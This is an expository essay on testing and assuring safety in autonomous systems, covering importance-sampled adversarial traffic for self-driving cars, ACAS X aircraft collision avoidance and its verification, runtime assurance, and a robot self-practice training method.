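*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *W*(*xᵢ*), with *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *I* is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. If the test traffic causes a crash on 1% of trips, and every such crash is 10,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, each one counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The same 10% margin then takes 384 × 0.99/0.01, or about 38,000 trips. They contain about 380 crashes, which add up to 0.038 after weighting, and 0.038/38,000 is again one in a million. Testers still have to observe almost as many crashes as before, but the crashes arrive 10,000 times as fast.

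A trip consists of many small decisions, so its weight is a product of ratios, one for each time step *k*:

*W*(*x*) = Π *P*(*u*(*k*) | *s*(*k*)) / *q*(*u*(*k*) | *s*(*k*)).

Here *s*(*k*) is the position and speed of every vehicle, and *u*(*k*) is what the surrounding vehicles do next. Suppose a car in the next lane would cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001, and the test raises this to 0.1. The weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 if the car cuts in, and by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 if it stays in its lane. The average factor is exactly 1, so the estimate is right on average, or unbiased, but only if every trip that could end in a crash has a nonzero probability in the test traffic.

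### Training the surrounding cars

Feng and colleagues fitted a model of ordinary driving to two large collections of recordings from the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 actions: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The team had to replace the standard driver models in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, because vehicles controlled by those models never crash.

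The test traffic drives normally except at selected moments, when one vehicle may do something dangerous. If the test altered every vehicle at every step, the weights would be products of thousands of varying ratios, and the estimate would be too noisy to be useful. A criticality measure, which estimates the risk of a crash within about a second, selects the vehicle and the manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability of the manoeuvre, from 0.001 to 0.999.

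The network learns this through reinforcement learning. Its reward is zero for a trip without a crash and negative for a trip with one, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. Crashes with large weights make the estimate noisy, so maximising this reward minimises the number of trips testers need. This goal differs from causing as many crashes as possible.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because crashes are so rare. Like Gigaflow's filter, dense reinforcement learning discards uninformative steps. It drops every step at which no available action would change the risk, then joins up the rest. The researchers proved that this leaves the average training signal unchanged and does not increase its variance. They also tested it on a simpler task in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for any crash. The filter removed 80.5% of trips entirely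 and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes with the filter, but the same algorithm made no progress without it.

Training can also go wrong and make the tested car look safer than it is. Suppose the network learns from traffic that it controls, and it gives some dangerous manoeuvre a tiny probability. The resulting crashes have enormous weights but almost never appear in the data, so the measured noise falls and training seems to be going well, even though the estimated crash rate is too low. Feng and colleagues saw this happen, and avoided it by collecting all the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

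### Speed-ups in simulation and on the track

Feng and colleagues counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
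| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the 400 m highway, the simulated car crashed on 1.58 of every 10 million trips in ordinary traffic and on 3.2 of every thousand in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rate estimated from the trained traffic agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. However, the 234 million ordinary trips contained only about 37 crashes, so the comparison would not have revealed an error much smaller than a third. The main reason to think the weighted estimate is unbiased is the mathematics behind it.

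The track tests used a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on a 4 km highway loop and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test site, while the other traffic existed only in a simulator. The car sent its position to the simulator by short-range radio. The simulator moved the virtual vehicles in response and sent their positions back, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The car braked and steered to avoid the virtual vehicles, and hitting one did no damage. The number of ordinary tests in the table implies about 1.2 crashes per million tests on the highway track and 1.4 on the urban one.

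The track tests covered planning and control but not perception, because Autoware received the other vehicles' positions by radio. The speed-up of more than 100,000 also depends on a simplified traffic model. The team expected the full model to need around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so they replaced it with simpler driver formulas with some randomness added. The speed-ups of 1,000 to 2,000 from simulation are a better guide to what the method can do with realistic traffic.

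### Failures the adversary does not look for

The criticality measure estimates which moves would endanger the tested car without information about how that car drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes the current version of the method, which uses a modeled human driver in place of the tested car. The criticality of a move is its probability in ordinary traffic multiplied by the probability that it would make the modeled driver crash. A driving system may have weaknesses that people lack, and this measure gives no basis for making the situations that expose them more common in the test.

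Suppose that half the crashes of the car that crashes once in a million trips come from cut-ins, and that the test raises the rate of these crashes to 1% of trips. The other half come from a software quirk, and the test leaves them at their natural rate of one in two million trips. In 38,000 trips, the chance that the quirk causes even one crash is about 2%. Testers would therefore usually report half the true rate, with a margin of error of about 10%. If the quirk did cause a crash, that crash would have a weight of 1 and add 26 crashes per million trips to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, because its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but somebody who runs the test once will almost certainly get a wrong answer with a margin of error that is too narrow.

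Large weights are a warning sign when they appear, but a hazard missing from the simulator, such as a ladder on the road or low sun in the camera, produces no such sign. The 2023 study modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather and other conditions for later work.

Developers who only want to find failures they can repair don't need the weights. However, an adversary rewarded for any collision can simply ram the tested car, and its developers learn nothing from that. *Dynasto* (2026), a testing method related to the adaptive stress testing used on aircraft systems, favours collisions in which the adversary drove plausibly, judged partly by safe following distances. Its simulation has one adversary on a two-lane highway. This kind of search finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

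### How realistic the traffic is

The weights convert results from test traffic into estimates for a model of ordinary traffic, so any error in that model carries over into the estimated crash rate. Recordings of normal driving contain too few crashes to show how often people make dangerous mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore add mistakes to the simulation. At each step, a simulated driver has some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They start from studies that attribute 41% of crashes to recognition failures and 33% to bad decisions, then adjust the error rates over repeated runs until the mix of simulated crashes resembles accident records.

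The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The calibration pushes the simulation towards crash statistics, so the close match is only limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. The researchers had no real data against which to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. A realistic rate of crashes between human drivers also does not establish that the simulated drivers would treat an autonomous car as real people do.

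The same paper applies the method to Autoware.Universe, the newest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers also gave it a driving test of 14 skills, using situations that human drivers can handle, and it passed six. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases and oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%. Where it passed, it was mostly overcautious. The open-ended traffic simulation also revealed that the software stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault nobody had set out to test for. Its developers then fixed the fault.

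These findings are useful, but Autoware crashes too often to be a hard test of a method designed for rare crashes. At its rate of three crashes per thousand miles, about 128,000 miles of plain simulation would give the rate to within 10%. A car as safe as a human driver would need 128 million miles, and its remaining failures may be the ones that a stand-in based on human driving misses. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because researchers can obtain it, and they note that it may fall short of commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a track, where it passed on both skills they tried, but these tests did not measure its crash rate.

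The 2023 track tests implied between one and two crashes per million tests for an older version of Autoware at the same site. The new figure is about a thousand times higher. The software, the traffic model and the unit of measurement all changed between the studies, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference. A crash rate from this method is meaningful only alongside the traffic model used to produce it.

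### Whether simulated failures happen on a track

Even with perfect simulated traffic, a gap would remain between simulation and reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure this gap in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road, and varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked and how long they paused. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe, meaning the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. The team then recreated seven cases at a test site in California, using a dummy on a motorised platform and a real car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system.

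Two of the seven cases had been unsafe in simulation. The team ran these two on the track eight times in total, and five runs (62.5%) were unsafe, including one collision. With only eight runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Of the 15 track runs of cases that had been safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. The one unsafe run is more worrying for anyone who wants to certify a car by simulation, because the car passed within 1.94 m of the dummy when the simulator had predicted 5.85 m.

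Repeated runs of the same case also varied widely. In one case, the closest approach ranged from 3 m to 14 m. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand, but Apollo also behaved differently in identical simulations. The most common cause of unsafe runs was a planner that kept switching between yielding and going ahead. Other causes included a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second and a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

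A newer study tries to separate the sources of the sim-to-real gap. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and compared four set-ups:

- pure simulation
- a real car that receives only simulated sensor data
- a real car whose own sensor data has virtual obstacles added
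- a real car with real obstacles

Pure simulation understated how much real driving varies. Using a physical car made the movements more realistic, but differences in what the car sensed affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Only the set-up that added virtual obstacles to real sensor data reproduced the failures seen in fully real driving. This casts doubt on track tests like those of 2023, which used a real car but sent it the other vehicles' positions by radio. But the evidence comes from a model car avoiding stationary obstacles in a room, which reveals little about interaction with traffic.

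Other recent work also finds that the gap remains. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, notes that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to a physical vehicle, and that engineers can waste time on false alarms caused by defects in the simulator. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. One added that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer, so the simulation may have tested a slightly different system from the one on the road.

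### Provable probabilistic safety

Some of the same researchers, including Feng and Liu, want to turn this kind of estimate into a formal guarantee. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, start from the observation that nobody has proved an autonomous car safe in every situation, and that the effort required grows prohibitively with the complexity of the system and its surroundings. They propose to prove a weaker claim, which allows some failures:

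E[*f*(*s*)] < θ, with *s* drawn from *P*(*s*).

Here *s* is a situation, *P*(*s*) is its probability in the real world, and *f*(*s*) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The left side is the failure rate, and θ is the highest rate society will accept. They cite a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft. Developers would first prove the system safe in the situations they can handle mathematically, then use statistics to bound the risk in the rest, and lower θ as the system improves.

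A simulated failure rate below θ is not enough for such a proof, because three kinds of error have to fit under the threshold as well:

simulated failure rate + Δ*f* + Δ*E* + Δ*P* < θ.

The sampling error Δ*E* comes from running a finite number of tests. Δ*P* is the error from differences between modelled and real situations, and Δ*f* is the error from differences between how the system behaves in the test and in the world. Importance sampling reduces Δ*E* very effectively but does not reduce Δ*P* or Δ*f*.

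The main difficulty is that Δ*P* and Δ*f* must be very small. Suppose θ is one failure per million trips and the simulation gives 0.8 per million, with a sampling error of 0.08. That leaves 0.12 per million for Δ*P* and Δ*f* together, or about one failure in eight million trips. He et al. suggest bounding Δ*P* by the largest gap between the modelled and real distributions, but they offer no way to establish a bound this tight for real traffic. Road tests would avoid the modelling errors, but a fleet that had driven far enough to confirm such a small discrepancy would already have measured its crash rate directly and wouldn't need the simulation.

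Near misses could help estimate the risk of rare crashes, because they are common enough to measure on real roads. A method described by He and colleagues records the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, treats a crash as a value below zero, and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the smallest gaps to the probability of a crash. They caution that the theory's assumptions may fail in most practical cases. A car that keeps generous gaps in normal traffic could also crash because its software fails to detect a pedestrian, and its record of near misses might not reveal this risk.

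## Aircraft collision avoidance and the limits of proof

Aviation regulators have already accepted a safety system whose advice comes from optimisation on a model of air traffic. ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of systems that warn pilots of possible mid-air collisions and tell them how to avoid one. Engineers can describe most encounters between two aircraft with a few numbers, so they can analyse ACAS X far more thoroughly than a driving policy. This makes it a good test of how much they can establish mathematically about a machine before it enters service.

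### From rules to a table of costs

Large airliners have carried an older system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), since the 1990s. It projects the flight paths of both aircraft as straight lines, assumes that pilots respond after five seconds, and chooses its advice using many hand-written rules. Crews don't always behave as the rules assume. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, as the air traffic controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice to the other crew.

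Rules like these are also hard to change. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices whose results are uncertain. In the version for airliners, a state *s* consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. An action *a* is a piece of advice, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute", or no advice. The model gives the probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of each possible next state. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision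 Avoidance Systems*).

The designers then assign costs *C*(*s*, *a*). A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very high cost. Issuing advice has a small one, as do strengthening it, reversing it, and asking for a large change in vertical speed. The expected total cost of an action is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

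where the sum runs over the possible next states and the minimum over the advice available in each. A computer solves this by dynamic programming. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where the costs are known, and works backwards one time step at a time. In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB.

Suppose the designers assign a penalty of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to a piece of advice. If advice would cut the chance of a near-collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 0.005 without advice and 0.011 with it, so the system should stay silent. If advice would cut the chance from 5% to 1%, the average penalty is 0.05 without advice and 0.02 with it, so the system should advise the pilot. The ratio of the two penalties determines how much risk the designers accept to spare pilots an unnecessary alert.

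In flight, ACAS X consults the table once a second. Its sensors don't give the exact state, so it averages each action's penalties over the possible states, weighted by their probability, and selects the action with the lowest average. Further penalties discourage descents near the ground and advice that conflicts with the other aircraft's.

ACAS X does not learn in flight. The optimisation doesn't involve trial and error either, because the designers supply the probabilities. The table stays fixed until somebody installs a new one, so test results continue to apply to it. This makes ACAS X easier to assess than a policy that keeps learning.

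### How the model shapes the advice

The optimisation produced some advice that surprised engineers with long experience of TCAS. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, waiting can be best, because either one may end up above the other. Early advice could send a pilot the wrong way and then have to be reversed.

Other features reflect the assumptions of the model. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, the table gives no advice in the last five seconds because the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. A pilot who reacted faster might have avoided the collision. The real system's model avoids this problem by covering a wide range of delays.

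Parallel runways caused a more practical problem. An early version of ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching them, even though it issued far fewer overall. The designers had left these approaches out of the optimisation model, and later developed a separate table for them. In both cases the table was optimal for a model that was wrong or incomplete.

### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

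Engineers simulate millions of encounters drawn from a statistical model because near-collisions are too rare to measure the system's benefit in real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, built the model from nine months of radar recordings over the United States. One part of the model draws the initial positions and speeds, and another determines how they change from moment to moment. For aircraft under air traffic control, the model generates both paths together, because a controller's instructions link them.

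The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = *P*(near-collision with the system) / *P*(near-collision without it).

A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and lower is better. Holland and colleagues reported ratios of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. Of every 10,000 near-collisions that would occur without a system, about 360 would occur with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X.

The 1.48% consists of 0.67 percentage points from unresolved near-collisions, which would also happen without the system, and 0.81 from induced near-collisions, which happen only because pilots follow its advice. ACAS X halved the induced risk compared with TCAS, but more than half of the remaining near-collisions were induced. A protective system introduces new failures, and these make up a larger share of the total as the system gets better at preventing the original ones.

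The size of the improvement over TCAS also depends on the encounters. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presented in 2018 for a later version:

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near-collisions with TCAS | Near-collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLCEM (the US radar model) | 6.0 million | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
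| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |

Both systems faced the same encounters, so these reductions can be compared with the 59% implied by the 2013 risk ratios. ACAS X was safer in every set, but no single number summarises its advantage. It also cut alerts by about half in a separate collection of real encounters.

A main aim of the project was to reduce alerts, because more than 80% of TCAS advice came during normal, safe operations, and pilots may stop trusting a system that keeps interrupting them. Holland and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which the team went through nine rounds of adjusting the penalties, recomputing the table and simulating it. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but told more pilots to climb or descend. The team then raised the penalty for advice that departed sharply from what the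 aircraft was already doing.

According to Katz and colleagues, the developers then flew 279 scripted encounters, which they used partly to check and correct the simulator. ACAS X later flew in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. This trial showed that the early warnings about nearby traffic and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

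### Searching for the most likely failure

A risk ratio measures the frequency of near-collisions but doesn't show how they happen. Lee and colleagues studied this with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. Importance sampling also makes failures more common in simulation, but its purpose is to estimate their rate.

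Let *xₜ* be the random events at time *t*, such as a pilot's decision to turn. The search tries to maximise

Π *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*), on condition that the path ends in a near-collision.

The reward at each step is log *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more probable paths score higher. At the end, the search receives a fixed reward for a near-collision or, if there was none, a penalty equal to the distance between the aircraft at their closest, so nearer misses are penalized less. Among paths that end in a near-collision, one that needs a single 1-in-1,000 event scores higher than one that needs three 1-in-20 events, which together have a probability of 1 in 8,000.

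The FAA supplied ACAS X as a closed program with hidden internal memory, so the researchers couldn't set its state directly. Instead, their search controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there, then try a different continuation.

The researchers found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. They chose two-aircraft starts that were likely to lead to trouble and put groups of three on converging courses, so these figures aren't failure rates. With the same computing time, plain random simulation of the two-aircraft cases found no near-collisions.

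Most of the two-aircraft failures required several unlucky events at once. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its advice but before the pilots responded. The pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft, and climbed towards it. Other failures involved sudden, aggressive manoeuvres that pilots almost never make.

ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters between three aircraft, however, all three received conflicting messages, followed the same vertical speed and kept converging. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it. The problem is hard to find by examining pairs, because the coordination works for any two of the aircraft.

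The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to alert late, which reduces unnecessary advice to pilots but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

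These searches simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed the collision avoidance system after a fixed delay, so they could not have produced the accident over Überlingen, in which a crew followed the controller instead. A search that finds no failures may also have missed some.

### What a proof about ACAS Xu covers

A proof can rule out failures that a search might miss. The best-known attempt at such a proof was for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Many drones climb too slowly to escape vertically, so ACAS Xu also advises turns. Advising turns requires a table with seven variables, including distance, bearing, relative heading and both speeds. Even ten values for each variable would give ten million states, and the actual table took up more than 2 GB. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in about 3 MB, but then needed to show that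 the networks didn't give dangerous advice between the points they had checked.

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that proves statements about neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, *z*), so it either outputs zero or passes its input *z* through unchanged. Once every unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network is a set of linear equations.

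For example, a network with a single unit might compute the output *y* = 2 × max(0, *x* − 1) + 0.5. The claim to prove is that *y* is at least 2 for every *x* between 2 and 4. The unit is off only if *x* is at most 1, so it is on throughout this range and *y* = 2*x* − 1.5, which is at least 2.5. This proves the claim for every input in the range, which testing inputs one at a time could not do because there are infinitely many.

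Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Reluplex uses the simplex method for linear problems to search for an input that would violate the claim. It considers a unit's two states separately only when necessary. If no input violates the claim, the claim is proved.

The team proved, for instance, that the networks they checked never rate "no advice" as the best option when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Some checks ran out of time. Another found an input for which a network disagreed with the original table, a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulation.

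Later tools handle much larger networks, including some that classify images. Their proofs about images are usually narrow, for example that slight changes to one picture will not change its label. In 2025 Katz and colleagues still described the ACAS Xu proofs as preliminary work, although the proofs had helped start a field. They expect that aircraft systems with neural networks will require new certification processes. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2026 that verifying an embodied AI system from end to end remains computationally intractable.

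Even a complete proof about an ACAS Xu network would cover only the step from its inputs to its advice, and those inputs are estimates. Lee and colleagues' simulator, for example, rounded the other aircraft's altitude to steps of 25 feet, and the system had to infer that aircraft's vertical speed from successive readings. If the estimate puts an intruder below the drone when it is slightly above, the network may give the drone the wrong advice even though that advice is provably right for the estimated position.

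Correct advice at each moment can also produce a bad sequence. In one simulated TCAS failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude just as the first advice arrived, so following it brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded. They crossed a third time while following the new advice and had a near-collision. A proof about individual pieces of advice does not cover this loop between the advice, the pilots' delays and the movement of the aircraft. A proof that did would need a model of all three, and would be only as reliable as that model.

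### Handing control to a simpler system

Runtime assurance uses a monitor and a simpler backup controller to avoid the need to prove anything about a complicated policy. It extends the Simplex architecture, an older design for fault-tolerant systems that is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) explains that Simplex brings the machine to a safe state and shuts it down, while runtime assurance keeps a minimal service going and can return control to the policy once it has recovered.

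This reduces what engineers have to verify, but the monitor must detect the danger while there is still time to act. The standard response to TCAS or ACAS X advice shows why. A pilot in level flight waits five seconds, accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Reaching that speed takes about 3.1 seconds, during which the aircraft climbs 39 feet. If the advice comes 20 seconds before the aircraft would meet, the pilot can climb about 336 feet in that time. If it comes ten seconds before, the pilot can climb only 86 feet, which is less than the 100 feet needed to avoid a near-collision.

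The fallback also needs a safe path to follow. An aircraft can't stop in the air, a descent is dangerous near the ground, and a climb may lead into other traffic. Lee and colleagues found encounters in which an aircraft had one neighbour below it and another descending from above, and they doubted there was any good escape. A monitor has to act before the machine gets into such a position, so it may interrupt the policy when the policy would have stayed safe on its own.

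The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for research, shows why such a fallback is useful. In 2023, AI agents trained in simulation flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, while safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. Nobody could prove in advance what the agents would do, so they needed an external safeguard.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns control barrier functions on the same aircraft. These are a way to correct a policy's commands gradually instead of switching it off. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states, such as the height above a permitted floor, and require that

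d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*.

With *k* = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above the floor the limit is 10 feet per second. The filter changes the command only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. It still depends on sensors to measure height accurately and on a good model of how quickly the aircraft can respond.

### Proof, simulation and the whole system

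Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system. Formal methods that work for fixed systems run into fundamental limits when the number of vehicles and people, their positions, and their effects on one another keep changing. Parts that are each safe can also fail to work together. If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same time and each strictly gives way to the next, none of them ever moves.

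They don't accept simulated mileage as sufficient evidence either. A low rate of accidents per simulated mile means little unless someone can explain how those miles relate to real ones and which situations the simulation covered. They want test programmes to explore a well-defined range of situations, but nobody yet knows how to specify that range fully for open traffic.

Zheng and colleagues give proof a larger role in their agenda. They propose compositional verification, in which engineers prove a guarantee for each part of a system under stated assumptions, then show that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. The perception component would output a structured description of objects, positions and uncertainties, so the proofs wouldn't have to deal with individual pixels. They present no system verified in this way.

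The two positions overlap. Sifakis and Harel also support proofs about individual functions, and suggest verifying the conventional parts of a system on the assumption that the learned parts work correctly. Zheng and colleagues also want scenario testing and runtime monitoring. The two groups disagree about whether guarantees for the parts can ever be combined into a useful guarantee for the whole system.

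Suppose engineers prove that an avoidance system always prevents a near-collision if its position estimates are accurate and the pilot responds within five seconds. In the encounters that matter, let the estimates be too inaccurate one time in 1,000 and the pilot too slow two times in 100. The chance of a near-collision is then at most

0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021, or 2.1%,

even if the two problems tend to occur together. The proof has removed one source of failure entirely, yet the guarantee is still weak, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from the pilot. Both figures have to come from observation or experiment.

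The history of ACAS X supports Sifakis and Harel on the system as a whole. Simulation supplied the risk ratios and reproduced the three-aircraft failure, and flights in real traffic exposed faults that remained after the simulations. Proof ruled out certain bad advice for every input in a stated range, which neither simulation nor flight tests could do. A compositional argument could make the tests more useful by identifying the assumptions that matter most. In the example above, engineers would learn more from measuring how quickly pilots respond than from simulating another million encounters in which every pilot responds on time.

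## Robots that become more reliable through their own practice

The designers of ACAS X could describe an encounter between two aircraft with a few numbers. Nobody has a comparable model of how a shirt crumples or how coffee grounds stick to a metal basket, so some robot developers let their policies practise on real machines. This avoids most of the sim-to-real gap, but each attempt happens in real time and people must clean up after failures.

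The American start-up Physical Intelligence presented one such policy, π∗0.6, in November 2025. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" into robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained it partly on its own attempts at folding laundry, making coffee and assembling boxes. They published a revised version of their paper at a robotics conference in July 2026 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026).

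### How small errors add up

Most models of this kind learn by imitating people who steer a robot through a task by remote control. Physical Intelligence's web page about its model, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains why imitation alone rarely gives dependable results. When the robot puts its gripper in a slightly wrong place, it creates a situation a little different from any in the training data, where it is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. The company says it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time this way, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

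Even without this effect, long tasks are demanding. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. To finish 95% of such tasks, the robot would need each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time. The ability to recover helps a great deal. A robot that notices and repairs four out of five of its errors has an effective failure rate of 0.2% per step, and finishes about 90% of the tasks. Demonstrations by skilled people contain few examples of recovery, because skilled people make few mistakes.

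### The RECAP method

Amin and colleagues call their training method RECAP. The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then from demonstrations of the task it will practise. After that, training runs in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts it works alone. In others an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong, which provides examples of recovery from the policy's own mistakes.
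2. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how much longer the task will take, or that it will fail.
4. The policy trains on all the data again. Each action now carries a label, positive or negative, that depends on whether the value function's predictions improved enough after it.
5. When the robot next works, the policy receives the positive label as part of its input, and produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

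The reward is −1 for every time step, with 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. Like Gigaflow's critic, the value function predicts the remaining reward, *V*, which is roughly minus the number of steps still to go if success is likely. The advantage of an action is

*A* = rewards over the next 50 steps + *V*(50 steps later) − *V*(now).

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain. If it predicts 330 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the gripper slips and the new prediction is 450 instead, the advantage is −100.

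This helps trace a failure to its cause. For example, a robot may pick up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) at a bad angle but have no trouble until it tries to lock the basket into the machine. If similar grasps led to long struggles in earlier attempts, the prediction worsens at the grasp, so the grasp gets the negative label.

Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of new data counts as positive. They always label human corrections as positive because they assume the expert acted well.

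The labels can make the policy better than its training data. Suppose the robot chose a good grasp in 30% of past attempts and a poor one in 70%, and that 80% of the good grasps and 20% of the poor ones have positive labels. Among the positive examples, the share of good grasps is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

A policy that reproduces the positive examples therefore chooses the good grasp 63% of the time. But it can't choose a grasp that never occurs in the data, so new solutions have to come from random variation in the robot's movements or from the human expert.

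### Results after practice

The robot had two arms with simple grippers, one camera between the arms and one on each wrist. Human raters judged whether each attempt met the criteria for the task. The baseline below is the same model after it was trained on demonstrations but before it practiced. Throughput means successful tasks per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected for practice | Reported result |
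| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 alone in each of two rounds | Success above 90%, throughput up by half |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Failure rate about halved, throughput more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Success above 90%, failure rate about halved, throughput more than doubled |
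| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 alone and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, throughput doubled in the second round |

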